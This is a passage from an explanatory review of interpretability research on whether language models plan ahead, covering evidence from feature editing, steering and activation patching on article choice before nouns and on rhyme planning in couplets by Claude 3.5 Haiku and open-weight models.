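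Setting the features to zero made "an" less likely where it was correct, and multiplying them made it much more likely. Multiplying them also worked well on the 4B and 8B models, which suggests that these models have a similar mechanism but often don't activate it strongly enough. When they wrongly wrote "a", they had far fewer noun features active than when they correctly wrote "an". As a control, Hanna and Ameisen edited the same number of randomly chosen active features. Zeroing those occasionally did harm, but multiplying them did not help.

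Neither edit had much effect where the correct article was "a", probably because "a" is the default. Suppose a model with no information about the noun gives "a" a probability of 80 per cent and "an" 20 per cent. If the noun features raise "an" to 90 per cent before "accountant", removing them lowers that probability by 70 points. If they raise "a" to 95 per cent before "biologist", removing them lowers it by only 15. A correct "a" is also weak evidence of planning, since a model that ignored the noun would usually write "a" too.

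### Could the noun feature promote "an" by itself?

The edits might work even if the model never works out which article fits the noun. A feature's output is a direction in the model's hidden states, and the direction for "accountant" might happen to be similar to the one that raises the score of "an". If the model already tends to write an article, this overlap would be enough to produce "an".

Hanna and Ameisen checked this by editing the noun features while freezing all the others, so that the edit could only affect the output directly. The effects were much weaker. Setting the noun features to zero did less harm, and multiplying them lowered the probability of the correct article as often as it raised it. So most of the influence must pass through intermediate features, such as those that promote "an".

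They also amplified the noun features while the models continued fragments of children's stories. The models often wrote the noun but seldom put "a" or "an" before it, which is further evidence that the noun features do not promote the article on their own. The features seem to influence the choice of article only where one is already due.

The direct route matters more in Chinese, where a counted noun needs a measure word that suits it, like "head" in "four head of cattle". In a small test with ten sentences, Hanna and Ameisen weakened the features for one noun and strengthened those for another. The measure word changed to match the new noun in 20 to 52 per cent of cases, depending on the model, and the rate generally rose with model size. When they froze the other features, the effect was still about half as large. They suggest that some measure words are so close in meaning to their nouns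 that the noun features promote them directly.

### Could "an accountant" be a single stored phrase?

A model might also treat "an accountant" as one long word made of several tokens. Writing "an" would then require no more planning than writing the first syllable of "accountant". Hanna and Ameisen reply that they found similar results in the verb task, where "is 1" is a much less plausible stored phrase. In that task, features for the number 1 activated features that promote "is", and editing them changed the probability of "is" as expected. This evidence makes the stored-phrase explanation less likely in general, but doesn't rule it out for common pairs such as "an apple".

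Invented words are a better test of that. Kim and Lee (2026), in *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, studied three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. Allomorphs are alternative forms of the same word or ending, such as "a" and "an". In the vectors that represent tokens before the first layer, they found a direction that separates words starting with a vowel sound from words starting with a consonant sound. They fitted it only to words whose spelling and sound agree, yet it correctly classified nearly all the exceptions, including "hour" and "university".

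They then made 500 artificial word vectors, statistically similar to those of real words, and varied each one only along this direction. They put the artificial word in a Chinese sentence and asked the model to translate the sentence into English, starting with "I saw". As the vector moved towards the vowel end, the model's preference shifted from "a" to "an". Because the words did not exist, the model could not have stored phrases containing them, so the experiment shows that the models generalise about sound. It does not test whether they select a noun in advance, because the word was already in the prompt.

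Kim and Lee used Wikipedia sentences in which the noun had not yet appeared. They trained a linear map from the model's hidden state just before the article to its state one token later, from which the model predicts the noun. At the best layers, the actual noun was among the map's top five predictions about 90 per cent of the time, far more often than at randomly chosen positions. These were favourable cases, because Kim and Lee kept only sentences where the model's top prediction was right for both the article and the noun.

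Kim and Lee also used the map to find the direction in the earlier hidden state that corresponds to a vowel or consonant sound in the coming word. Changing the state along this direction alone switched the article in 84 to 90 per cent of cases at the best layers. The effect is strong, but it may not involve the noun. In late layers, the hidden state already contains the choice between "a" and "an", and a map trained to predict the next word could use that choice, because "an" nearly always means a vowel sound follows. If it did, the edit may have switched the article directly. Kim and Lee acknowledge that their method does not identify the exact computation.

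### The weaker result in Spanish

The Spanish task gave much weaker results. Recall for "la" improved with model size but never exceeded 0.6, and the models sometimes missed "el" as well. Editing the noun features had little effect, mainly because there were few to edit. Those that Hanna and Ameisen found responded to the English word for the noun, which has no grammatical gender and so doesn't indicate which article to use.

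They suspect that Qwen-3 is not very capable in languages other than English and Chinese. Kim and Lee found the same kind of advance information about the noun in Italian and French models, which fits this explanation. However, they tested choices that depend on sound, such as French "l'" before a vowel, so it is still unknown whether a model with better Spanish would plan for gender.

### Changing the answer at the end of the question

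Maar and colleagues looked for the same effect without tracing features. They tested many more models, 23 from four families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They made ten pairs of nouns that take different articles, such as "eye" and "heart" or "elephant" and "whale", and tested each pair in both directions, which gives the 20 noun pairs in their data. For each noun, they wrote 13 questions that suggest it as the answer, and they used these questions to compute a steering vector from one noun in a pair to the other. They added the vector at a single token at or near the end of a new question, then let the model answer.

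Steering made the target noun more common in the answers. Steering towards a noun that starts with a consonant also made "a" more common and "an" rarer, and steering towards one that starts with a vowel did the reverse. This happened in all 23 models. On questions that strongly suggested the original noun, the target appeared much less often than in answers to its own questions. Steering worked better on neutral questions such as "What large mammal is endangered?", which either noun could answer. Maar and colleagues infer that the plan is probably spread over several positions and layers.

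The steering vector may contain more than a planned noun. Questions about eyes and questions about hearts differ in subject, so adding the vector could act much like changing the question. The model would still need information about the new noun before writing the article, but it might not select that noun until after the question ends. The answers to the two groups of questions also take different articles, so the vector could make "a" or "an" more likely independently of the noun.

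A smaller experiment on Gemma3 27B addresses this last possibility. Maar and colleagues asked questions such as "There were 7 keys but 4 were lost. How many keys are left?" and steered between the answers 1 and 3. When the correct answer was 3, steering produced "is" in 9.4 per cent of cases and "1" in 9.0 per cent. For the question about keys, the figures were 93 and 58 per cent. To test whether the verb had caused the change in the number, they also added "is" to the prompt without steering, and the model never wrote "1". In these cases, the vector affected the number as well as the verb.

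Steering in the opposite direction does not support the same conclusion. When the correct answer was 1, the model switched to "are" in 52.8 per cent of cases but never wrote "3", which is what would happen if the vector changed only the verb. The evidence that one representation controls both words therefore comes from a minority of cases in one direction.

The 23 models in Maar and colleagues' study include some with only 1 billion parameters, whereas the smallest Qwen-3 models in Hanna and Ameisen's study never wrote "an". The two results are compatible because Maar and colleagues' test was easier. They chose easy questions, showed the models one example answer with "a" and one with "an", and accepted any shift in how often the articles appeared as a positive result. Hanna and Ameisen required the right article for each description. Small models may have a weak tendency to match the article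 to the noun that becomes reliable only in larger models.

### How far a one-word plan reaches

In the accountant example, the noun is only two tokens past the end of the prompt, the shortest distance that Hanna and Ameisen's definition of planning allows. The edits to the noun features are good evidence that the 14B model does not simply choose an article first and then a noun to fit it.

At the word "is", the model computes the noun features and uses them to choose the article in a single pass through its layers. It does not have to keep the noun in memory, because once "an" is part of the text, it can work out "accountant" again from the description. A plan for a rhyme has to influence several words before the rhyme, so success with articles does not show that a model can sustain a plan. The same Qwen-3 models showed little backward planning when they wrote couplets.

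Myopic training could also teach a model this kind of plan, because information about "accountant" improves the prediction of the very next token, "an". But the incentive may be weak. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that models learn to plan only after they run out of simpler ways to reduce their loss, and always writing "a" is already right in most cases. Teacher forcing may weaken the incentive further, since a model that fails to predict "an" in training still receives the correct "an" before it predicts the noun.

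## A rhyming couplet written by Claude 3.5 Haiku

An article usually comes just before its noun, but a rhyme comes at the end of a line, so a plan for the rhyme has to influence more words. Lindsey and colleagues studied one line by Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They gave the model the heading "A rhyming couplet:" and the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Choosing the most probable token at each step, the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

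The last word has to rhyme with "grab it" and make sense in a poem about a carrot. An improvising model would handle both requirements only when it reached that word, while a planning model would represent "rabbit" before writing "His".

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, reports that the researchers set out to show that the model did not plan. They expected to find two parallel paths, one for making sense and one for rhyming. That expectation makes it less likely that they read planning into ambiguous results, but it doesn't rule out errors caused by their tools.

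### From "grab it" to "rabbit"

Lindsey and colleagues used an attribution graph to trace the output "rabbit" back to the features that contributed to it. Important parts of the path ran through features at the line break.

Features active at "it", the end of the first line, activate features for words that rhyme with "it", "et" or "eet". At the line break, these activate features for words that could end the second line, including "rabbit" and "habit". Six words later, the "rabbit" features strengthen another group of features, which raise the score of "rabbit" as the next token. Other features in the graph promote the sounds inside a possible rhyme, such as the "ab" that "rabbit" shares with "grab".

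The model therefore had features for two possible endings before it wrote the first word of the second line. Lindsey and colleagues count this as a sign of planning, because the model represents alternatives rather than only predicting what it is about to write. But this is weak evidence unless the features influence the line. A reader who sees only the first line could also list "rabbit" and "habit" as likely endings, and the two features might represent a similar forecast.

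A second graph, traced back from the word "like", suggests that the model also plans backward, choosing earlier words that lead to "rabbit". The same "rabbit" features at the line break activate features for comparisons, which are normally active before phrases such as "like a". The comparison features then promote "like", three words before "rabbit" is due.

Lindsey and colleagues found important information, including this rhyme, at line breaks and punctuation marks in several of their case studies. For example, features for harmful requests are often active at the line breaks after such a request. Line breaks and punctuation marks carry little meaning of their own, and every later token can attend to them.

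Storing "rabbit" there also resembles the pre-caching that Wu, Morris and Levine describe, because "rabbit" seems to have little effect on the choice of the next token, "His". In an experiment described below, the researchers suppressed "rabbit" and the line still began with "His hunger was".

### What 30 million features add

The cross-layer transcoder for this study has 30 million features across all layers of the model. According to Ameisen and colleagues, an average of 235 are active at each token. Researchers can use these features to search for a plan without first guessing what it contains. A linear probe can find only a property it has been trained to find, so to use one here, researchers would have had to suspect that the line break contained the last word of the next line. Lindsey and colleagues suspected that it did not, and they used the graph to find where to look.

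The features also represent "rabbit" and "habit" separately, so the researchers can suppress one candidate and see whether the other takes its place. Patching the whole hidden state at the line break would replace both candidates, along with everything else stored there.

The graphs are simpler when features can span several layers. A model often strengthens the same concept in one layer after another. An ordinary transcoder represents this as a chain of nearly identical features, but a cross-layer transcoder can represent it as a single feature. For one prompt about capital cities, Ameisen and colleagues report an average path of 2.3 steps with a cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with a separate transcoder for each layer. But the shorter path may omit steps that the model takes.

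The transcoder's 30 million features reproduce the model's MLP outputs with a normalised error of 21.7 per cent. The graph represents what they miss with error nodes, which influence other nodes but have no inputs and no interpretation. The path through "rabbit" is therefore only part of the computation, and other paths to the same word may run through the error nodes.

### Suppressing "rabbit" and injecting "green"

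Lindsey and colleagues then edited the features in the original model. They had labeled and grouped the features before measuring the effects, so they could not adjust the groups to fit the results.

To suppress a feature, the researchers set its activation to a negative multiple of the original value, which is a stronger edit than removing the feature. If the activation is 2, removing the feature lowers it to 0, while a multiplier of −1 lowers it to −2. This doubles the change and gives the feature a value it never has naturally, because activations in this transcoder cannot fall below zero.

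When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" at the line break, the model ended the line with "habit", the other candidate in the graph. Maar and colleagues quote one of the new lines, "His hunger was a powerful habit". It drops the comparison "like a starving", which would not lead to "habit" as naturally as "a powerful" does. The edit therefore changed both the rhyme word and the words leading to it, which meets both of the conditions that Hanna and Ameisen set for latent planning. Lindsey and colleagues measured such effects by having the model write the whole line 500 times in each experiment and estimating the probability of each final word.

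The researchers also injected a planned word that the model had not chosen. They took a feature for "green" from a different poem, where it had played the same role as the "rabbit" feature does here. The "green" feature responds to the word in many contexts, including misspellings. When they activated it at the line break, the model wrote a line that made sense and ended in "green", although it did not rhyme with "grab it".

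### Moving the edit to other tokens

If the model stores its plan at the line break, the same edit should have less effect elsewhere. Lindsey and colleagues tested this by suppressing "rabbit" and "habit" and adding "green" at one token at a time, then measuring the probability that the final word would change. Only the edit at the line break had an effect.

The "rabbit" and "habit" features are active only at the line break, so suppressing them elsewhere predictably did little. Adding "green" is more informative, since it introduces the same new information at every position. Surprisingly, it failed just before the last word. The model computes the last word from the hidden state at that position, so a strong enough push towards "green" should produce it directly. Apparently, the feature does not simply make the model write "green" next. The graph fits this reading, because the features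 that directly promote "rabbit" at the end of the line are separate from those that represent it at the line break.

*Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) separates three claims within this result: the effect occurs at a single position, that position is the line break, and features for the planned word are active there before the line begins. The first claim alone is compatible with improvisation, because an edit just before the last word could change the output without any earlier plan. The second and third make the result evidence for planning, and Lindsey and colleagues report both for this couplet.

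Jacopin points out two weaknesses in the test. It uses a single poem, and Lindsey and colleagues do not document how strong the edit was. The strength matters because a weak edit might affect only the most sensitive position, while a stronger one might work at several. In Jacopin's own experiments on small open models, the most effective strength ranged from 1 to 25, depending on the set-up.

A more general objection is that moving an edit from token to token shows where the edit has the most effect, which may not be where the model chooses a rhyme. Every later word can attend to the line break, so an edit there could be unusually effective even if the model normally stored nothing important at that position. For the carrot couplet, the graph partly addresses this objection because it shows "rabbit" and "habit" features at the line break in the unedited model.

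In their editing experiments, Ameisen and colleagues keep attention patterns fixed at their original values. If they did the same in the location test, the injected "green" could affect the last word only through the model's existing attention to the line break, either directly or by way of the words in between. The edit would then have used an existing route for information. But fixing attention also makes the test less realistic, because a different plan might normally change which earlier tokens the model attends to.

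### Twenty-five other poems

To see whether the effect extended beyond one couplet, Lindsey and colleagues injected the features for "rabbit" and "green" into a random sample of 25 poems. The model ended its line with the injected word in 70 per cent of cases. They give these examples of success:

| First line | With "rabbit" injected | With "green" injected |
|---|---|---|
| The silver moon casts its gentle light | Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit | Upon the meadow's verdant green |
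| The clouds are gray, the raindrops fall | Soft and slow like a timid hare | And all the world is wet and green |
| Boxes of books, a reader's delight | Filled with stories that make pages hop and bounce like a rabbit | Shelves lined with stories, vibrant and green |
| There once was a bot named Claude | Who loved to chat like a rabbit | who tried to be helpful and green |

None of the injected words rhymes with the first line of its couplet, but the model's original second lines did. For example, without an edit, the model followed the line about the moon with "Illuminating the peaceful night".

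Some of the new lines clearly lead up to their final word. In the poem about books, "hop" suggests a rabbit five words before "rabbit" appears. A meadow and a world wet with rain both suit "green". Other lines do much less to prepare for the ending. Three of the four "green" lines join the word to another adjective with "and", which would work for almost any subject, including a helpful bot. Three of the four "rabbit" lines use a comparison with "like a", the construction that the features promoted in the carrot couplet. The model may have a few convenient ways to fit a given word at the end of a line. Using them still counts as backward planning, but it is simpler than composing the whole line around the word.

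The line about raindrops ends in "hare". Since Lindsey and colleagues list it as a success, their figure of 70 per cent may include lines that end in a word with a similar meaning to the intended one. The example also suggests that the injected feature represents the idea of a rabbit as well as the word. If so, the model still had to choose the word later.

### Natural plans and injected ones

Researchers made the model end a couplet about a carrot with "green", which does not suit the subject or rhyme with "grab it". This could mean that the model plans its endings, or only that researchers can control them by intervening at the line break. Anthropic describes the result as evidence of both planning and flexibility.

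There is a good argument for that view. No one trained the model to respond to injected features. If information at the line break can determine both the last word and the words before it, the model must have learned to use such information, most likely because it often stores a planned ending there. If the injected feature acted only as a new topic, the model might write about green things, but it would not put "green" at the end of the line so often.

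The argument is incomplete because an artificial edit can activate a pathway that the model does not use on ordinary text, as Grant and colleagues warn. The success rate is also weak evidence of how often the model plans without an injection. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, but the injections worked in 70 per cent of cases. If the two sets of poems were similar, some injections must have worked in poems where the researchers found no natural plan.

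Suppressing the "rabbit" features is better evidence of natural planning, because they were active before anyone edited the model. With them suppressed, the model wrote a different line that ended with another candidate it had also represented on its own. The suppression used an unnatural negative activation, so it would be useful to see whether a milder edit causes the same change. Replacing the hidden state at the line break with one from another real poem would be a fairer test, and researchers have since tried this on open models.

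The graph and the suppression experiment together are good evidence that the model planned its rhyme in the carrot couplet. The injections show that the line break can control the ending in many other poems, but not that the model usually chooses its endings there.

### What the graphs can miss

Lindsey and colleagues offer two explanations for the poems in which they found no planned words. The transcoder may lack features for the words the model planned, or the model may not always plan. Their method cannot easily distinguish these explanations. Finding a feature for a planned word is evidence of a plan once an edit confirms the feature's effect, but failing to find one does not show that the model improvised. We therefore cannot take "about half" as an estimate of how often Claude 3.5 Haiku plans its rhymes.

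The method as a whole calls for similar caution. The graphs gave satisfying insight for roughly one prompt in four, and the couplet is one of those successes. Lindsey and colleagues describe their published cases as a biased sample, and as proof that certain mechanisms exist in particular contexts. They tried to choose their cases before running the confirming experiments, which reduces the risk that they kept only the cases where the edits worked. But they could choose only cases that their tools made visible, and a graph is more likely to reveal a plan when a single word has its own features. They doubt that a fixed set of features could represent more complex plans, and leave open how a model might combine features to form them.

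The confirming experiments are also less precise than the graphs. A graph predicts the effect of each feature on every feature it connects to, but Ameisen and colleagues usually edit several features together and check only the direction of the effect. They also tend to try different layers and use the one where the edit works best. In their more systematic tests, the predictions were reasonably accurate a few layers after an edit but much worse many layers later. So the claim that "rabbit" affects the line is better supported than the exact chain of features in between. As Lindsey and colleagues say, the most reliable check is a change in the model's final output, and the rewritten lines show such a change.

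Anthropic estimates that understanding the graph for a prompt of tens of words takes a few hours of human effort, which helps explain why the detailed evidence comes from so few poems.

Maar and colleagues call that evidence a small number of persuasive examples from one model, and note that outside researchers cannot reproduce it. Anthropic does not release the weights of Claude 3.5 Haiku, so others can ask the model for couplets but cannot inspect or edit its hidden states. Researchers can repeat the full method on an open model, but training a cross-layer transcoder for even a modest one takes days on a high-end graphics processor. Maar and colleagues turned to steering vectors partly for this reason.

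## Rhyming couplets in open-weight models

Anyone can download an open-weight model, such as Google's Gemma, Alibaba's Qwen or Meta's Llama, and edit its hidden states. In 2026, four studies used these models to look for the kind of rhyme planning that Anthropic's researchers had found in Claude 3.5 Haiku, and reached different conclusions. Maar and colleagues call implicit planning a universal mechanism, present in models with as few as 1 billion parameters. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that Qwen-3 models plan forward for a rhyme but do little backward planning. Ma and Rui tested 14 models and found that only one, Gemma-3-27B, relies on a rhyme stored at the line break. Jacopin (2026), in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, reports that two small models commit to rhymes, and that several simpler methods failed to detect this commitment.

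The results are easier to reconcile than the conclusions, because the researchers edited different positions and did not all mean the same thing by "planning".

### Editing the end of the first line

Researchers can test whether a model plans its rhymes only if it can rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen gave Qwen-3 models 985 first lines of couplets. After "Two hearts entwined where vows take root", the 14B model wrote "A love that grows in tender fruit", while the 0.6B model wrote a line ending in "sing". The 14B model rhymed about 60 per cent of the time, or about 80 per cent if only the vowels had to match, as in "craze" and "page". Maar and colleagues also found that larger models generally rhymed more consistently, and that instruction-tuned models rhymed better than their base versions.

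In all three of the larger studies, editing the end of the first line could change the rhyme. Maar and colleagues chose ten rhyme families, each a set of words with the same ending sound, such as "-ight", and steered models between 20 pairs of them. For each family, the model wrote 50 second lines for each of 20 test lines, giving 1,000 couplets per family. Steering at the last word of the first line worked in all 23 models. The new rhyme appeared about as often as the models normally rhymed, except in the models that were weakest at rhyming, such as the base version of Gemma-3 1B.

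Hanna and Ameisen edited features instead. Qwen-3 uses some features for a rhyme's vowel and others for its final consonant. They multiplied the features of the original rhyme by −3 and those of a rhyme from another couplet by 7. The 8B and 14B models then produced the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time. Ma and Rui patched the last word in all layers at once, and the new rhyme appeared in 42 to 90 per cent of completions in every model with at least 3 billion parameters. In the two models where they tried it, replacing the hidden state with zeros or with one from an unrelated sentence almost never produced the new rhyme, so general disruption does not explain the effect.

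These edits change the rhyme, but they may not change a plan. In a low layer, editing the hidden state of "fright" is nearly the same as replacing the word in the prompt, which would change the rhyme even in an improvising model. In one of their successful patches, Ma and Rui replaced the state of "dark" with that of "night" in the lowest layer, and the model ended its next line with "light". In Maar and colleagues' study, steering at the last word also typically worked in the lower layers. The edited state contains the sound of the coming rhyme, but only because "fright" has that sound, and it would presumably contain it even if "fright" appeared in a news report.

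Edits in higher layers are harder to interpret because the model may already have turned the sound of "fright" into something more like an instruction to end the next line in "-ight". In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, Ma and Rui could change the rhyme by patching the last word at any layer, so the models still use that position late in their computation. Researchers could test what information the models use from it by copying the late-layer state of "fright" from ordinary prose into a couplet. If the model still rhymed with "fright", the sound of the word would be enough to explain the result.

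### Moving the rhyme to the line break

The line break is a better place to look for a plan, because the token there is the same whatever the rhyme. Ma and Rui's probes predicted the coming rhyme word more accurately from the line break than from the first word of the second line, and the difference grew with model size. In the Gemma-3 family, it rose from 11 percentage points in the 1B model to 38 in the 27B model. In the Qwen3 and Llama-3 families, models with up to 8 billion parameters showed no clear difference, but the largest models did.

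They then patched the line break, using five pairs of prompts and 20 completions per pair at each layer. In one pair, the first lines ended in "fright" and "fear". The prompts already included the opening words of the second line, such as "and hoped that", so a successful patch had to influence a word several tokens later. In Gemma-3-27B, the share of completions with the new rhyme peaked at 63 per cent in layer 33. The 95 per cent interval is wide, from 48 to 78 per cent, because the rates for the five pairs ranged from 40 to 90 per cent.

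When Ma and Rui patched the line break in all layers at once, the new rhyme appeared in 67 per cent of completions in Gemma-3-27B, but in at most 7 per cent in each of the other 13 models. Despite the successful probes, the largest Qwen and Llama models took the rhyme from the rhyme word rather than the line break.

Ma and Rui describe a handoff in Gemma-3-27B. In the lower layers, patching the model's state at the last word of the first line changes the rhyme, while patching it at the line break does not. Around layer 30 of 62, the effect at the last word drops sharply and the effect at the line break rises. By then, the line break carries the rhyme information, and the model draws on it there to produce later words.

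Ma and Rui looked for the attention heads that move the rhyme information to the line break. Each layer has several attention heads, which work in parallel and can each draw on different earlier tokens. Ma and Rui ranked the heads in layers 27 to 45 by how strongly each attended from the line break to the last word. Three heads gave that word 95 to 99 per cent of their attention. Replacing the output of any single head had no measurable effect, and replacing the top three together had almost none. Replacing the top five, all in layers 28 and 30, produced the new rhyme in 46 per cent of completions.

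Those replacement outputs came from a run on the other prompt, so they could also contain information from elsewhere in the line. A stricter test isolated the route from the last word to the line break:

1. Ma and Rui ran the "fright" prompt with only the hidden state of the last word replaced by the one for "fear", and saved the output of each head at the line break.
2. They ran the original "fright" prompt again, with no change to the last word, and inserted the saved outputs of the five heads at the line break.

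The new rhyme now appeared in 57 per cent of completions, which is 90 per cent of the effect of replacing the whole hidden state at the best layer. Random sets of heads had no effect, and neither did the highest-ranked MLPs. The five heads therefore seem to account for most of the effect, although the 90 per cent figure is very uncertain because it comes from only five prompt pairs. With 15 heads, the rate fell to 32 per cent.

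Maar and colleagues independently found that steering at the line break works well in Gemma-3-27B and in the older Gemma 2 9B, which Ma and Rui did not test. Size alone is therefore unlikely to explain the handoff, since Gemma 2 9B responds to edits at the line break while the larger Gemma-3-12B, Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B do not. Tokenization cannot be the whole explanation either. Gemma models have separate tokens for a comma and a line break, which Qwen and Llama merge into one, but the smaller Gemma-3 models still show no handoff.

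Some evidence that Gemma 2 9B stores the rhyme also comes from examining the model without editing it. Maar and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that resembles a transcoder but reconstructs a hidden state instead of imitating an MLP. One feature responds to words that rhyme with "night". In couplets with this rhyme, it is also active at the line break after the first line, where another rhyme is due, but not at the one after the second. If the feature only reflected the sound of the preceding word there, it should be active at both. A similar feature in Llama 3.1 8B does not respond to the line break in this way, which fits the failure of steering in that model.

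A model that stores the rhyme at the line break may not need to. Maar and colleagues blocked later tokens in Gemma-3-27B from attending to the last word of the first line, the line break, or both. The model rhymed poorly only when both were blocked, although the words before the rhyme led up to it best when neither was. The line break therefore seems to be the usual source in this model, with the rhyme word as a backup. The handoff is harder to describe as a final decision if the model can still use the original word.

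The line break also doesn't necessarily contain a chosen word. Maar and colleagues tried to steer the model towards "light" or "night" after a first line ending in "tight". Both words rhyme with "tight", so a plan for the sound alone would not favour either. Steering changed the probability of the intended word by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma 2 9B and 50 in Gemma-3-27B, less than steering between rhyme families could achieve. They suggest that planning for specific words may emerge in larger models. In these two, the line break seems to hold mainly the sound of the rhyme, whereas Claude 3.5 Haiku had separate features there for "rabbit" and "habit".

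### Fetching the rhyme near the end of the second line

In Qwen-3, information about the rhyme seems to stay at the end of the first line until the second line is well under way. Hanna and Ameisen took up to 100 successful couplets from each model and traced the rhyming word back through the model's features. One couplet began "Fury burns where calm once stayed", and Qwen-3 14B continued with "Hope flickers where the shadows laid".

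Partway through the second line, features that signal the approaching end of a line activate. They direct attention back to the end of the first line, where other features mark the end of a line of poetry. Attention then copies the features for the "-ayed" sound into the second line, where they eventually promote "laid".

Since the feature graph cannot show why attention turns back, Hanna and Ameisen tested this step by editing features. When they multiplied the features that signal an approaching line end by 5 early in the second line, all but the smallest model rhymed more than two tokens sooner. Sometimes the models kept rhyming, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray". Multiplying the same features by −5 reduced rhyming from 100 per cent of these couplets to below 20 per cent. Suppressing the features that mark the end of the first line had a similar effect. The new lines were still fluent,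 so the edits had not simply damaged the models' ability to write.

They also identified the five attention heads in each model whose attention to the first line fell most when the features for an approaching line end were suppressed. Diverting only those heads' attention from the first line also reduced rhyming, but rhyming remained 20 to 30 percentage points higher than when the features were suppressed, so these heads probably account for only part of the features' effect.

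Gemma 2 9B also uses the rhyme late in the second line, although it can store the rhyme at the line break. Maar and colleagues steered the model at the line break in layer 27 and looked for positions in the second line where its predictions changed sharply. At those positions, two attention heads in layers 30 and 31 accounted for most of the steering effect. The researchers showed this by running the model without steering but replacing the two heads' outputs with those from the steered run.

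One first line ended in "brick", and the model had reached "And stood for years, enduring". Normally it preferred "every trick", but when steered towards "-ain" it preferred "sun and rain". Maar and colleagues subtracted the score, or logit, of the first token of the normal continuation from that of the steered one. The difference was −2.6 without steering, 5.48 with steering and 4.61 when they replaced only the outputs of the two heads. The share of the steering effect that the heads recovered was therefore

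$$\frac{4.61-(-2.6)}{5.48-(-2.6)} = \frac{7.21}{8.08} \approx 89\%$$

Across four couplets, the share ranged from 59 to 93 per cent. In the couplet where it was 66 per cent, the difference remained negative, so the model's original continuation was still more likely. Four couplets are too few to show that the heads matter this much in general, especially since the researchers chose positions where steering had a strong effect.

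Throughout the second line, the two heads attend to both the last word of the first line and the line break, but they affect the next word only at certain positions, usually near the end. MLPs in layers 30 to 39 then use this information to predict particular words. In Gemma 2 9B, the rhyme is therefore available from the start of the second line but mostly influences the output towards the end, which is also when Qwen-3 retrieves it.

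### Whether the earlier words prepare for the rhyme

A model that retrieves a rhyme a few words before it is due can still plan backward over that short distance. Maar and colleagues tested for backward planning in a different way than Hanna and Ameisen did.

In their regeneration test, Maar and colleagues take the second line of a couplet that the model has written, remove its last word, and delete the first line so that nothing indicates a rhyme. The model then completes what remains, such as "And stood for years, enduring every". If it writes "trick" or another "-ick" word more often than chance, the line itself must make that rhyme more likely. The chance level is the average rate at which words from the other nine rhyme families appear.

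All 23 models scored above chance. This is the main evidence from unedited couplets for the claim that planning is universal, but a shared subject could explain some of the effect. If the first line ends in a bird's "wing", the model may keep writing about birds, and "sing" is a likely last word for a line about birds. The model would then score above chance even if it did not consider the rhyme until the end.

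The steered version of the test avoids much of this problem. After the line about the bird's wing, Gemma 2 9B originally wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When Maar and colleagues steered it towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". The first line was the same, but the words before the rhyme changed to suit the new ending. Across the models, regeneration recovered the target rhyme from steered lines about as often as the original rhyme from normal lines. The subject may still have some influence, because a steering vector made from many lines about "night" and "light" could also contain ideas of darkness and brightness.

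Even if steering the first rhyme word changes only the input and not a plan, just as replacing "wing" with "flight" would, this result shows that the words before the new rhyme depend on its sound. It does not show when the model started to use that sound.

Hanna and Ameisen keep the first line, continue to steer the model towards the new rhyme, and compare how it completes two unfinished second lines, one it wrote originally and one it wrote under steering. In the bird couplet, these would be "Soaring above where true joy will" and "Soaring above bathed in a golden". If the words written under steering prepare for "-ight", the model should produce an "-ight" word more often after them than after the original words. Qwen-3 produced the new rhyme about equally often after both.

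Hanna and Ameisen also had the models continue the steered line without steering. The models returned to the original rhyme in nearly 60 per cent of cases, compared with almost 100 per cent after their original words. This difference is weak evidence that the original words prepared for the original rhyme, because the researchers had selected couplets in which the model had already rhymed successfully after those words, so a rate near 100 per cent was almost guaranteed.

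Regeneration measures whether a line contains clues to its rhyme, while Hanna and Ameisen's comparison measures whether the new words make the rhyme easier to produce for a model that already has the rhyme sound. A line can contain clues that such a model doesn't need. For example, "golden" suggests "light" to a reader who hasn't seen the first line, but a model steered towards "-ight" might rhyme just as well after "where true joy will", perhaps by writing "ignite". Hanna and Ameisen's result is evidence against strong preparation in Qwen-3, but it does not rule out a weaker effect.

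The regeneration test is also easier to pass because it removes only one word. A model could write most of the line before the rhyme affects its word choices, retrieve "night" three words before the end, and write "in the" to lead up to it. With "night" removed, the line would still favour that word, so the model could score above chance. The late retrieval that Hanna and Ameisen found could produce this result.

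Both studies checked how early in the line steering begins to change the words. In an example from Maar and colleagues, steering Gemma-3-27B from an "-ee" rhyme to an "-ight" rhyme changed its most likely next word right after "Now", the first word of the second line. Hanna and Ameisen found that steered lines from the 8B and 14B Qwen-3 models diverged from the originals sooner than lines that differed only through random sampling. In the 0.6B and 1.7B models, steering had no more effect than sampling. Early changes show that steering affects more than the last word, but they don't show that the new words help set up the rhyme.

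Hanna and Ameisen did find hints of planning for short phrases. In a small minority of couplets, a feature for a specific word such as "night" was active before the word was due, and helped produce "in the night". They tested such features on fragments of children's stories, where the model should have little reason to plan for any particular word. They multiplied the features by 3, 5 or 7 and looked for continuations that made sense and contained the word, with the words before it changed to suit it. One story originally continued with a girl who "saw a cat and started to follow it". With the "night" feature amplified, she "saw a cat in the night".

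The highest share of continuations that met all three conditions was 10 per cent, in the 14B model. Larger models more often produced the word and adapted the text before it, so the ability seems to grow with size. The low rate shows that these features don't reliably organise a sentence. It doesn't measure how often the models plan on their own, partly because strong steering sometimes made them insert the word where it didn't fit or write only that word.

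### Whether simpler methods miss a plan

Jacopin uses the term prolepsis for an early commitment that attention heads carry forward and no later layer corrects. The experiments used cross-layer transcoders for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. Gemma 2 2B never rhymed after a single line, but rhymed 78 per cent of the time when the prompt began with a couplet in a different rhyme. Each prompt was therefore a complete couplet followed by a second couplet missing its last word. In one, the third line ended in "about" and the fourth read "And found a hidden passage".

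Jacopin first tried six methods on Gemma 2 2B, including steering vectors and activation patching, but none made the target word the model's top prediction. Editing transcoder features worked better. Suppressing the features for the "-out" rhyme and adding one for "around" raised the probability of "around" from about 5 in 100 million to 46 per cent, but only when the edit was at the final token of the prompt.

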